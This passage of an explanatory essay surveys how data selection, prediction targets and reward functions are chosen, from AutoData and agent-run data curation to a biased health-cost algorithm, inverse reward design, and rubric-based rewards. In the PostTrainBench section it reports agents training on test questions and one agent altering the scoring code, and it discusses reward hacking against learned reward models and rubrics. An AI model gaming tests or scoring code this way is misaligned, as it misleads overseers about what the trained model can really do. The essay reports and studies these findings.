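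the score model that minimises the validation loss of the proxy model, where the proxy model minimises the sum of (weight × loss) over the training documents

If the proxy model does badly on the validation text, the software changes the score model to weight the documents differently, then trains the proxy model further. The finished score model rates the whole pool, and the large model trains on the top 20%. With C4 as the pool, a billion-parameter model reached a given performance 1.7 times as fast as with the best earlier method. The method didn't need examples of good writing or ratings from another language model, but the researchers still chose C4 and the validation text.

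A document that helps early in training may add little later, once the model has learned what it contains. *OPUS* therefore scores candidate documents again at every training step. It compares the change each document would make to the model with the change that would lower the loss on a reference set, which consists of documents from the pool that resemble popular benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects what the model trains on at every step. Models trained this way scored 2.2 percentage points higher across ten benchmarks than models trained on randomly selected documents, and their training took 4.7% more computation.

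### AutoData: letting an agent write the rule

In all these methods, researchers wrote the selection rule and software worked out its numbers. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, had language models write the rule itself, as a program. The search is for

f* = arg max over f of J(A(f(D, x, B)))

D is the pool, x is a list of features recorded for each document, and B is the number of documents to select. The program f returns a selection, A trains a model on it with fixed settings, and J scores that model. The search keeps f*, the program whose model scores highest.

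The pool was ClimbMix, a collection of 553,155,584 English documents that NVIDIA had already filtered and balanced. Each program had to select 14,374,266 of them, or 2.6%. The program could use a document's length, the variety of its wording, its topic and format, and how easily a small language model could predict its text.

At each step, a language model received the earlier programs and their scores and wrote a new one. Training a large model on every selection would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on 880,000 of the selected documents, which took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. They did this four times for each program, from different random starting points, to reduce the effect of chance.

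They ran separate searches for two objectives. One was validation loss on ClimbMix documents they had set aside, measured in bits per byte, where a lower number means better predictions. The other was CORE, an average over 22 tests of reading comprehension, common sense and general knowledge. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote 200 recipes for each objective, 1,200 in all.

The best recipe for validation loss came from GPT-5.5. It fills a third of the budget, 4,791,422 documents, entirely at random. For each remaining place, it draws three more documents and keeps one of them, using the score

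score = variety + predictability × (variety + 1) / 2 + length + density

Density is the number of characters per token. The length and density terms are highest for typical documents and fall as a document's length or density moves further from typical in either direction. Variety and predictability each lie between −1 and 1. If a document's predictability is 0.9 and its variety is 0.8, the middle term adds 0.81, but with a variety of −0.8 it adds only 0.09. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so without this adjustment for variety the recipe would favour boilerplate.

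The recipe then subtracts up to half of the average score for documents with the same topic and format, which stops a few high-scoring categories from filling the selection. Finally, it adds random noise and keeps whichever of the three documents has the highest total. A document with a score of 1 is chosen over two documents with scores of 0 about 58% of the time.

Because the recipe chooses a third of its documents at random, each kind of document should keep at least about a third of the share it had in the pool, however badly it scores. A strict cut-off could eliminate a kind that scores badly. The best recipe for CORE, also from GPT-5.5, chose half its documents at random.

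The three language models wrote quite different rules. GPT-5.5 and Claude used topic and format in about 90% of their recipes for validation loss, while Gemini used them in only 1–2%. Whoever picks the language model therefore affects whether the selection rule uses topic.

### A small gain that disappears at larger sizes

Meng and colleagues trained models of five sizes using their two best recipes, unchanged. They compared the results with those from random selection and three human-designed methods: a classifier like DCLM's, a filter that keeps moderately predictable text, and a mixture of topics chosen by regression. The table gives validation loss in bits per byte.

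| Selection method | 125M | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9484 | 0.8477 | 0.7806 | 0.7346 | 0.7055 |
| AutoData, searched on validation loss | 0.9475 | 0.8473 | 0.7802 | 0.7349 | 0.7065 |
| AutoData, searched on CORE | 0.9529 | 0.8474 | 0.7791 | 0.7334 | 0.7064 |
| Topic mixture | 0.9550 | 0.8529 | 0.7848 | 0.7401 | 0.7124 |
| Predictability filter | 0.9605 | 0.8638 | 0.7983 | 0.7545 | 0.7267 |
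| DCLM-style classifier | 0.9954 | 0.8886 | 0.8202 | 0.7766 | 0.7499 |

Up to 897 million parameters, the better of the two recipes beat random selection and all the human-designed methods by a statistically significant margin. Its advantage over random selection was less than 0.2% at every size. At 897 million parameters, only the recipe searched on CORE was still ahead, and at 1.3 billion neither was. Using whichever recipe happened to do better at each size also slightly overstates the search's performance.

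On CORE itself, no gain was significant. The largest model scored 0.273 with the recipe found by searching on CORE and 0.261 with random selection, but scores varied too much among the three training runs to rule out chance. At 537 million parameters, random selection had the highest score.

The human-designed methods had a higher validation loss than random selection at every size, partly because the validation documents came from ClimbMix itself. They have about the same mix of contents as a random sample of ClimbMix, which puts any filter that changes the mix at a disadvantage. But the DCLM-style classifier also scored below random selection on CORE at the four larger sizes. ClimbMix's makers had already removed much of the poor text, so another filter probably had little left to remove except useful variety. A filter that works on raw web pages may need redesigning for a pool that has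 already been filtered.

### What the score leaves out

Meng and colleagues took their validation documents from the same pool as the training documents, so the two sets have the same gaps. If the pool contained no Swahili, no recipe could select any, and the validation score would be the same however well the trained model handled Swahili. Searching a million recipes instead of 1,200 wouldn't fix either problem.

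Rare text affects the score only slightly more than absent text does. Suppose African American English makes up 0.03% of ClimbMix, the share measured in FineWeb, and a recipe halves the model's loss on those pages from 2 bits per byte to 1. The validation loss would fall by about 0.0003, while repeated training runs with random selection differed by around 0.0002 at the smallest size. If the recipe made room for this text by dropping other documents, and the loss on everything else rose by 0.0004, the recipe would rank lower than before. The search would then discard it, even though it had greatly improved the model for speakers of the dialect.

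The features could make this worse, because GPT-5.5's best recipe favours text that a small language model predicts easily. If that model's own training data contained little of a dialect, the model will probably predict the dialect poorly, and the recipe will then tend to reject it.

Balancing by topic and format helps only with differences that those labels record. Lee and colleagues point out that selection based on coarse groups can miss rare knowledge within a group. Their method compares the changes that individual documents would make to a model and prefers documents whose effects differ. It can therefore favour an unusual page with a common topic and format, but it too can choose only from the pages in the pool.

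The researchers would have to fix both the pool and the objective. If they added only a Swahili test, every recipe would do badly on it because the pool has no Swahili documents. If they added Swahili documents without a test, each one selected would replace an English document and tend to raise the validation loss, so the search would favour recipes that left the Swahili out.

### When the agent gathers the data

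Many studies of AI agents as data curators give the agents a fixed pool of data. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, asked coding agents to choose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for training a model that answers questions about images. The agents could not change the training procedure or the tests. The best result after ten attempts was an average score of 33.7 on eight tests, compared with 31.9 for random selection, 33.3 for the best published method the researchers tried and 37.1 for training on all the examples.

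The agents mostly adjusted the proportions of different sources and seldom tried a new type of rule; in one typical session, only two of ten attempts did. Giving the agents a list of strategies or access to research papers changed little, but requiring them to adapt a published method at every attempt produced better selections. The agent in *CurateEvo* (2026), which also works from a fixed raw collection, rewrites its selection program after studying the trained model's failures on a development set. This gives it a more specific reason for each change.

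Some agents generate new training examples. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), the agent decides what data to generate and how to revise it, while the training procedure and the official tests stay the same. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents web access and let them choose all the data and the training method. Each agent had ten hours on one graphics processor to raise a small model's score on one named test. Models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2%, up from 7.5% before training, while the versions released by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. The agents were from early 2026, and scores had more than doubled in about six months.

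An agent got a model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly. Google's official version of the model scored 67%, but Google had trained it for many uses, while the agent had worked only on that test. This illustrates how strongly a narrow objective shapes the data an agent gathers.

An agent that controls its data can also raise its score without making the model more useful. The rules prohibited training on test questions, but the researchers flagged 23 cases of this or similar contamination across five agents. In an early trial, an agent altered the scoring code.

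Contamination can also happen by accident when data comes from many places. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how a company checked its own training data against 30 benchmarks. The company removed 20,671 examples, which were only about 0.09% of the data but matched 6% of the benchmark questions. Some matches were paraphrases or translations, which a search for identical text would miss.

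In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent both problems. Their agents searched Hugging Face for data on mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming, and the researchers rejected examples too similar to the tests. After each of five rounds, an agent saw its model's results on one set of tests. The researchers then measured final performance on another set that the agent never saw.

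The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised scores on the hidden tests by an average of 2.3 percentage points, but mathematics scores often fell. Its largest gain was 14.8 points in medicine, partly because the model learned to end its answers with the letter of an option. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, scores on the visible tests peaked before the last round, so further data gathering had undone some of the progress.

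Each agent also tended to favor certain datasets. The researchers measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of datasets they shared by the number that appeared in either run. The overlap averaged 24% for two runs of the same agent and 7% for runs of different agents. It was no higher when both runs were training the same model, so the agents were not adapting much to what each model lacked. The agents also added fewer new datasets as a run went on. Wang and colleagues warn that agents inherit the biases of their sources and add their own selection bias, and recommend checking for bias before anyone uses such data in practice.

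An agent with access to Hugging Face can look for Swahili text, which removes one of the limits in the Swahili example. But the study covered only English, so adding Swahili text would probably not have raised any of the five scores, and it would have used part of the agent's budget for training data.

### When the system can change its tests

An agent can be given more control over training without being allowed to change the objective. The agents in *TrainExplorer* (2026) revise the training code as well as the data, but the goal is still to find the strategy with the highest evaluation score, as in AutoData. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), an agent sets a goal for each round based on earlier results, but measures success with the benchmark's own evaluation program.

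Other systems can identify what is missing from their own training data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes ALAS, which writes a curriculum for a subject and retrieves current information from the web. It turns this information into questions and answers, trains the model on them, and revises the curriculum based on the results. This could fill a gap that no person had listed. But if the model has no information about a topic, it may leave the topic out of both the curriculum and the evaluation, and good results would not reveal the omission.

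*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can replace its own evaluators. The system improves the code of AI agents instead of selecting training data, but it has the same problem of how to change a test without making it worse. For tasks such as writing scientific papers, where no benchmark can score the result directly, an AI reviewer judges which writing agents are best. The system also develops alternative reviewers. At set points, one of these can replace the current reviewer, but only if it scores better on a fixed set of papers that people have already accepted or rejected. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer.

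A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from agents developed this way, compared with 21.8% when the reviewer never changed. Some reviewers had been too lenient toward AI-written papers. The researchers corrected this by also rewarding new reviewers for rejecting papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted. This produced a reviewer about equally strict with human and AI work.

The fixed human decisions limit how far the evaluators can drift. Write Q for a reviewer's true score on that set, and suppose the system estimates each Q with an error of at most η. Then

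Q(new reviewer) ≥ Q(old reviewer) − 2η

With estimates accurate to within one percentage point, a replacement can be at most two points worse than the reviewer it replaces. But Q is an average over the fixed set, so a new reviewer could misjudge every paper from a rare field and still be chosen for doing slightly better on the rest. If the set has no papers from that field, Iacob and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover the field, and the reviewer's judgement of such papers could get worse with every replacement.

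## Choosing the goal: labels, proxies and reward functions

AutoData searched for the training data that would give a model the best score, but its researchers decided what the score measured. That decision can be wrong even when nothing is missing from the data. A hospital could have complete records on every patient, train an accurate model on them, and still pick the wrong patients for extra care because the model predicts the wrong thing.

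### Predicting costs to find sick patients

Many US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so software helps decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools.

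The algorithm predicts a patient's total medical costs for the next year from one year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their later costs and health.

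The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care for Black patients later cost an average of $35,541, and care for white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same scores.

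The two results fit together because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and childcare, which affect even insured patients, as well as discrimination and lower trust in doctors. An accurate prediction of costs therefore underestimates Black patients' needs. Records on more Black patients could have improved the cost predictions without correcting this underestimate.

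To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally healthy. The share of patients above the cut-off who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers separately trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

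| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of chronic conditions that flared up | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Each model also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so someone checking overall accuracy could have accepted any of them. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. A new label that combined health with costs reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

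Doctors made the final decision about most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition counts only if someone has recorded it, so people who rarely see a doctor can look healthier than they are. This resembles selective labels, because the record depends on an earlier visit. Software can help compare such proxies. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes AEquity, a method that needed data from only 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of the same three labels, although people still had to propose those labels.

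### How a vague aim becomes a target

In data science, problem formulation means turning a practical aim into something a model can predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants creditworthy customers and might predict missed payments. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe this process at a company where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months.

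A subsidiary with the pseudonym CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. A manager asked the data scientists to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would remain customers. After some debate, the staff agreed that a good lead was someone the particular dealer would finance. But few dealers told CarCorp which people they had approved, so the data scientists had too little data to predict this.

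The staff turned to credit scores, which strongly affect loan approval. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges, such as 476–525. Suppliers used different, overlapping ranges. Market research suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the analysts treated leads with scores above 500 as good and reduced the task to predicting whether a lead's score was above or below 500.

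Many people fell in the 476–525 range, which straddled the cutoff. The models did little better than chance at predicting which side they were on, and the company eventually halted the project. The data scientist blamed the data, while a business analyst blamed the customers' circumstances, since people can have bad credit for thousands of reasons that no dataset records. By then, both were explaining why they couldn't predict a credit score, which was not what the manager had asked for.

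CarCorp changed its goal because it lacked records of dealers' decisions, and chose a target for which it had some data. None of the targets measured whether a loan would be good for the borrower. Passi and Barocas found that people rarely discuss such ethical questions openly when they formulate a problem, even though the choice of target can determine whether the result is fair.

### A reward function that leaves something out

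In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act instead of to predict. It tries actions, a formula called the reward function calculates a numerical reward, and training adjusts the program to collect more of it. In Go, the reward can depend only on who wins, but a robot's designer has to put a value on everything that matters and can overlook things that never came up during design.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and discourages crossing grass. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight in, because the reward function has no penalty for lava, or gives lava an arbitrary value if it relies on software that recognises only dirt and grass. The gap is in the goal. Adding maps with lava to the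 training data wouldn't close it, because a robot with no penalty for lava would learn to drive through it.

The researchers' remedy treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that she wrote one that works well on the maps she had in mind. The robot then estimates how likely each possible intention is:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

The symbols have these meanings:

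- w is one possible set of intended values, with a number for each kind of terrain.
- w̃ is the set of values the designer wrote.
- M̃ is the training environment, meaning the maps she had in mind.
- P(w) is how likely w seemed before the robot saw the written values, and P(w | w̃, M̃) is how likely it seems afterwards.
- φ̃ is how much of each terrain the robot crosses, on average, when it follows w̃ on the training maps.
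- w·φ̃ multiplies each amount by its value in w and adds up the results, which gives the worth of that behaviour if w is what she wanted.
- β is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing reward functions.
- Z̃(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over all the reward functions she could have written, where φ is the terrain the robot would cross with each.
- ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot rescales the results to add up to 100%.

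Suppose a training map has two routes to the target, one across ten squares of dirt and the other across six squares of grass. The robot loses 1 point for each dirt square it crosses. Its designer could have written either of two reward functions, one leading it across the dirt and the other across the grass, and she wrote the first. The robot isn't given the penalty she intended for each grass square, which could be 1 point or 3.

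If the penalty for grass is 1 point, the grass route loses 6 points and the dirt route loses 10, so she would have made a poor choice. With β at 1, the fraction in the formula is e^−10 / (e^−10 + e^−6), or 1.8%. If the penalty is 3 points, the grass route loses 18, and the fraction is e^−10 / (e^−10 + e^−18), or almost 100%. If the two penalties seemed equally likely at first, the robot now calculates a probability of about 98% that the designer meant the penalty to be 3 points.

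Neither route crosses lava, so the amount of lava is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z̃(w). Changing lava's value in w therefore changes nothing. Although the robot has learned a lot about grass, each possible value for lava remains as likely as before.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot cautious. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth +10, 0 or −10 points. On a new map, the direct route crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses 11 squares of dirt, for a total of −11 points. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that plans for the average scores the direct route at −4 and drives through the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case scores the direct route at −14 and takes the detour.

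Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of likely values and plan for the worst of them at each step. In their simulations, the training maps had no lava and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot that planned this way entered the lava less often than one that maximized the reward as written.

The method also helped with a shortcut in the reward function. On some training maps, two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain, so a reward based on either one produced the same behaviour, just as colour and shape both fitted the pet classifiers' labels. On the test maps, lava gave the same reading as grass on one sensor and the same reading as the target on the other. The robot couldn't determine which sensor the designer had meant it to rely on, so it went to a target that registered as a target on both.

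Planning for the worst case makes a robot avoid unfamiliar *good* things too, such as a pot of gold. Both the cautious robot and the literal one did worse when the reward relied on software that sorted all terrain into the familiar kinds. The literal robot did worse because the software sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot had to infer the designer's intentions from terrain the software had already sorted, which made it harder to work out which values were uncertain. The method also needs a set of possible intentions that includes something close to the real one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected robots would eventually have to ask their designers about unfamiliar cases.

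In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, and software infers a common intention from all of them. The designer no longer has to find one formula that works everywhere, but if none of the environments contains lava, the robot still learns nothing about it.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

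People can often tell which of two results is better even if they can't write a formula for it. Developers of language models use this by showing people pairs of answers and asking which they prefer. A reward model then learns to score answers so that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

People compare answers, and software works out a reward function from their comparisons. If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, this function predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with high scores.

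The reward model learns from examples, so its training data can have gaps too. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which training toward a learned reward eventually made answers worse according to a "gold" reward model, the experiment's measure of true quality. This is called reward hacking, in which the score rises while the thing it is meant to measure gets worse. A likely cause is that training leads to answers unlike any that people compared, and the reward model scores such answers unreliably. Some developers combine several reward models to reduce the problem.

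### Reward functions written by language models

A language model can also write the reward function as computer code. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's code, and asked for 16 reward functions. They trained a simulated robot with each one and measured how well it did the task. GPT-4 then received the best function, with statistics from the robot's training, and wrote 16 more. After five rounds, the system kept the best function it had found.

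The robots did at least as well as robots trained with experts' reward functions on 24 of 29 tasks. A simulated robot hand learned to spin a pen, which the researchers report as a first. Giving GPT-4 only the overall score, without the detailed training statistics, lowered results by an average of 28.6% on one group of tasks.

Eureka automated the search for a useful reward function, but people still had to define success by supplying a fitness function, the test that measures it. A separate reward function is useful because many success tests give only a yes or no, so a robot that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from. A reward function can also give points for partial progress, such as moving the fingers closer to an object.

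The definition of success could also be incomplete. In one experiment, people watched a humanoid robot run and wrote comments, which GPT-4 used instead of the fitness function to improve the reward. With the revised reward, the robot ran a little more slowly than with the original, but its gait was safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 users preferred it.

Later systems often keep this division of labour. *EvoNav* (2026) writes reward functions for robot navigation and saves computation by screening them with simple rules and short trials before full training. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) similarly searches for reward functions for satellite networks and scores them with a fitness function based on simulated network performance.

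### When software writes the success test

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, also tried to automate the success test. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a description of the machine and the aim, writes its own measures of performance, and uses them to choose among reward functions. They ran it ten times on each of five simulated tasks, then judged the results with measures they had written themselves. Another version of LEARN-Opt used these human-written measures during its search.

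| Task and measure | Existing reward function | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run | With human-written measures, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid robot, speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 4.53 |
| Robot arm, share of time with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
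| Pole on a cart, squared error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.8 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 6.9 |

LEARN-Opt's best run beat the existing reward function on four of the five tasks, but its average run was worse on all of them. Supplying human-written measures helped a lot with the four-legged robot and the quadcopter, hardly changed the results for the humanoid and the robot arm, and made the average worse for the pole. Cardenoso and Caarls recommend running the system several times and keeping the best result. But they used their own measures to identify the best run, so these results don't show how well LEARN-Opt would choose among its runs without those measures.

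They also ran Eureka on the same tasks, and it nearly always failed to get the robot arm to open the drawer. Its average was 0.07, compared with 0.36 for the existing reward function. They attribute this to the simulator's code, which didn't contain enough information about the task's aim. Eureka had a correct success test for this task, but that didn't make up for the missing information.

### AI feedback in a racing game

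AI feedback is another way to do without a numerical success test. People write the principles, but an AI model, rather than a person, uses them to compare results. A short set of principles can guide any number of comparisons, but an omission in it can affect all of them.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) stated the goal for a racing game in one sentence: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, and the researchers trained AI drivers with five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared the drivers in pairs, using race data and video, to select the best. One of the researchers wrote comments on that driver for GPT-4o to use in the next round. In a second version of the system, a language model wrote the comments instead.

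| | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Final drivers within limits on collisions and leaving the track | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Final drivers that placed better than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Sony AI trained GT Sophy, a superhuman driver, with a reward function that experts had refined over time. The limits came from its own record, so people also supplied the final test of good sportsmanship.

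GPT-4.1's comparisons matched those of human experts 74% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (79%). With video alone, GPT-4.1 matched the experts only 63% of the time. However, the researchers measured this on drivers from the version with human comments, so GPT-4.1 may have judged the drivers in the other version less well. Even with a better judge, comparisons can't show that every driver is unacceptable. If all five hit too many cars, the judge can still pick the best one, whereas a person can say in comments that none is good enough.

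### Grading rubrics

Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and programming because software can check an answer against the known solution or run tests on the code. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) explains that developers use rubrics where no such check exists. A rubric is a list of criteria, written by experts or by a language model, and an AI judge decides which ones an answer meets. The reward is

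points for the criteria met / points for all the criteria

Suppose a rubric for answers about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for mentioning risk factors. An answer that does all three gets all 10 points, which is scaled to a reward of 1. If it also recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, it still gets 1, because no criterion covers doses. The rubric has the same kind of gap as the reward function that left out lava.

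*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found evidence of such gaps in a model trained on medical questions. Three strong AI models compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The judge used in training was also strong, so the main problem was what the rubrics left out. Because all the judges were AI models, this doesn't prove that doctors would have found the answers worse.

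A weak judge can cause a different failure by giving credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this by grading the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger one. If one judge is always more generous by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's lag further behind, the model is learning to exploit the training judge's mistakes. This check can't find a missing criterion, though, because both judges grade with the same list, so both would give full marks to the answer with the dangerous dose.

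*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* instead repairs defects in rubrics before training starts. Leaving out criteria at random may make a rubric harder to exploit, but it can't add the missing criterion about doses. Someone has to think of that criterion, or find it, before training can reward it.

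## Whether these choices can be left to machines

A doctor reading the chest-pain rubric might notice that it doesn't mention doses, and so might a program that compared the rubric with records of medication errors. People who want a person to do this work anyway can have different reasons. Some think a machine can't choose data or goals without people. Others accept that it could, but expect it to choose less well than people would. Still others think people have a right or a duty to make these choices, however well a machine would make them.

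These claims need different kinds of support. Logic might show that a machine can't choose by itself. Experiments can show whether it chooses worse than people do, and the answer may change from year to year. Neither logic nor experiments can settle who is entitled to decide. A country could keep jury trials even if software judged guilt more accurately, on the grounds that a defendant's fellow citizens should decide.

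### The regress argument

An automatic selector ranks datasets or goals by some criterion. If another program chose that criterion, that program also needed a criterion, and so on. The chain must end in something that none of its programs chose. In AutoData, it ended with Meng and colleagues, who fixed the pool and the score.

Tom Mitchell explained in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) why data alone can't supply the missing criterion. Suppose that cases have three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds of case, and that the training data covers five of them. The other three kinds can be labeled in 2³ = 8 ways, all of which fit the data perfectly. Each unseen kind is labeled yes in four of these ways and no in the other four. To choose one labeling, a program must use something besides the examples, such as a preference for simple rules. Data alone can't supply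 the goal either. A hospital's records can show what patients cost and how ill they were, but not which of the two should determine who gets extra care.

If getting its starting point from outside disqualifies a program from choosing, the same argument disqualifies people. A doctor who thinks illness matters more than cost got that view from her upbringing, her training and perhaps evolution, and she didn't select all of these by a criterion of her own.

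The regress also doesn't determine how much people must specify. In the Gran Turismo experiment, one sentence about winning fairly guided the writing of dozens of reward functions. A shorter instruction leaves more for the system to fill in, and inverse reward design is one way for a system to stay cautious about what the instruction left out. So the argument shows that every selector needs a starting point from outside, but not that people must make each selection. The usual reason for taking that starting point from people is that the system is supposed to serve them, but this is a claim about who is entitled to choose, which the regress doesn't prove.

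### Cases a search was never offered

A search can find only the best option within its reach, so no amount of computation could have added Swahili to AutoData's English pool. On this view, people have to decide what goes into the pool.

This is correct for a fixed pool, but an agent that can search the web, run a simulator or pay for new recordings can add to its own pool. It then has to find out what is missing. One way is to sample at random from the system's actual use, which doesn't require anyone to guess what the gap is. If a kind of case makes up a share f of all use, the chance of finding at least one in n random cases is

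1 − (1 − f)^n

If one case in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 10,000 cases from the system's use has about a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. Software can draw this sample as well as a person can. But someone or something still has to recognize that the system got the case wrong, and a confident wrong answer looks like any other answer. The sample also leaves out people who can't use the system at all.

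Being able to generate the missing cases isn't enough either. KataGo could have generated any legal Go position, but self-play did little to steer it toward large rings of stones.

People miss cases for similar reasons. KataGo's developer added ring positions only after other researchers had trained a program that exploited them. As a student at MIT, before she worked on *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini used face-tracking software that didn't detect her face until she put on a white mask. The software's developers could have tested it on more faces like hers. In both cases, someone outside the original team exposed the gap by using or attacking the system. The argument therefore supports outside checks more than it supports having people make the choices, since the outsider that beat KataGo was itself a program.

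### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide decisions differently, into prediction and judgement. Prediction uses available information to produce missing information, and judgement is working out how much each possible outcome is worth. They argue that as machines make prediction cheaper, judgement becomes more valuable, because a prediction is useful only to someone who knows what the outcomes are worth.

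A medical example shows the difference. Suppose a model estimates the chance p that a patient has cancer, and a clinic has to decide whom to send for a biopsy. If it wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible, it should do the biopsy when

p > harm of a needless biopsy / (harm of a needless biopsy + harm of a missed cancer)

If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold for doing a biopsy is a cancer risk of 1/51, or about 2%. If it is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A patient with a 5% risk gets a biopsy in the first case but not in the second. Better training data would make the 5% estimate more accurate, but it wouldn't determine whether the clinic should use 10 or 50.

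Software can still learn to predict what people would say about such trade-offs, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. The reward models used to train chatbots learn to do this from people's comparisons of answers. A machine may therefore be able to do some of the judgement in a decision as well as some of the prediction. But such a model is least reliable for new kinds of decision, because there are few human judgements for it to learn from.

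The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith means something more demanding by judgement. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he contrasts it with reckoning, the kind of calculation that he thinks current systems do. A system with judgement would be committed to getting the world right and would check its own categories against it. A program that predicts medical costs only reckons, because it can keep reducing its error on the cost label without checking whether cost is the right thing to predict.

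Language models have made this contrast harder to test. A current model given the aim of a care programme may well produce the objection that cost is a poor measure of need. Smith's supporters could reply that the model is only repeating an objection from its training text. But if it produces such objections as often and as aptly as doctors do, its lack of commitment is no longer a reason to expect worse choices. It could still be a reason not to give the model responsibility. Smith doesn't claim that only humans could ever have judgement, and people often fail to exercise it, as when CarCorp's staff settled for predicting credit scores.

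### Whose errors count

Some choices have no technically correct answer because reducing one group's errors increases another's. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to miss their hearings, and two groups of defendants miss hearings at different rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would miss a hearing | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged by the software | 500 | 200 |
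| Flagged, and would miss a hearing | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but would have appeared | 200 | 80 |

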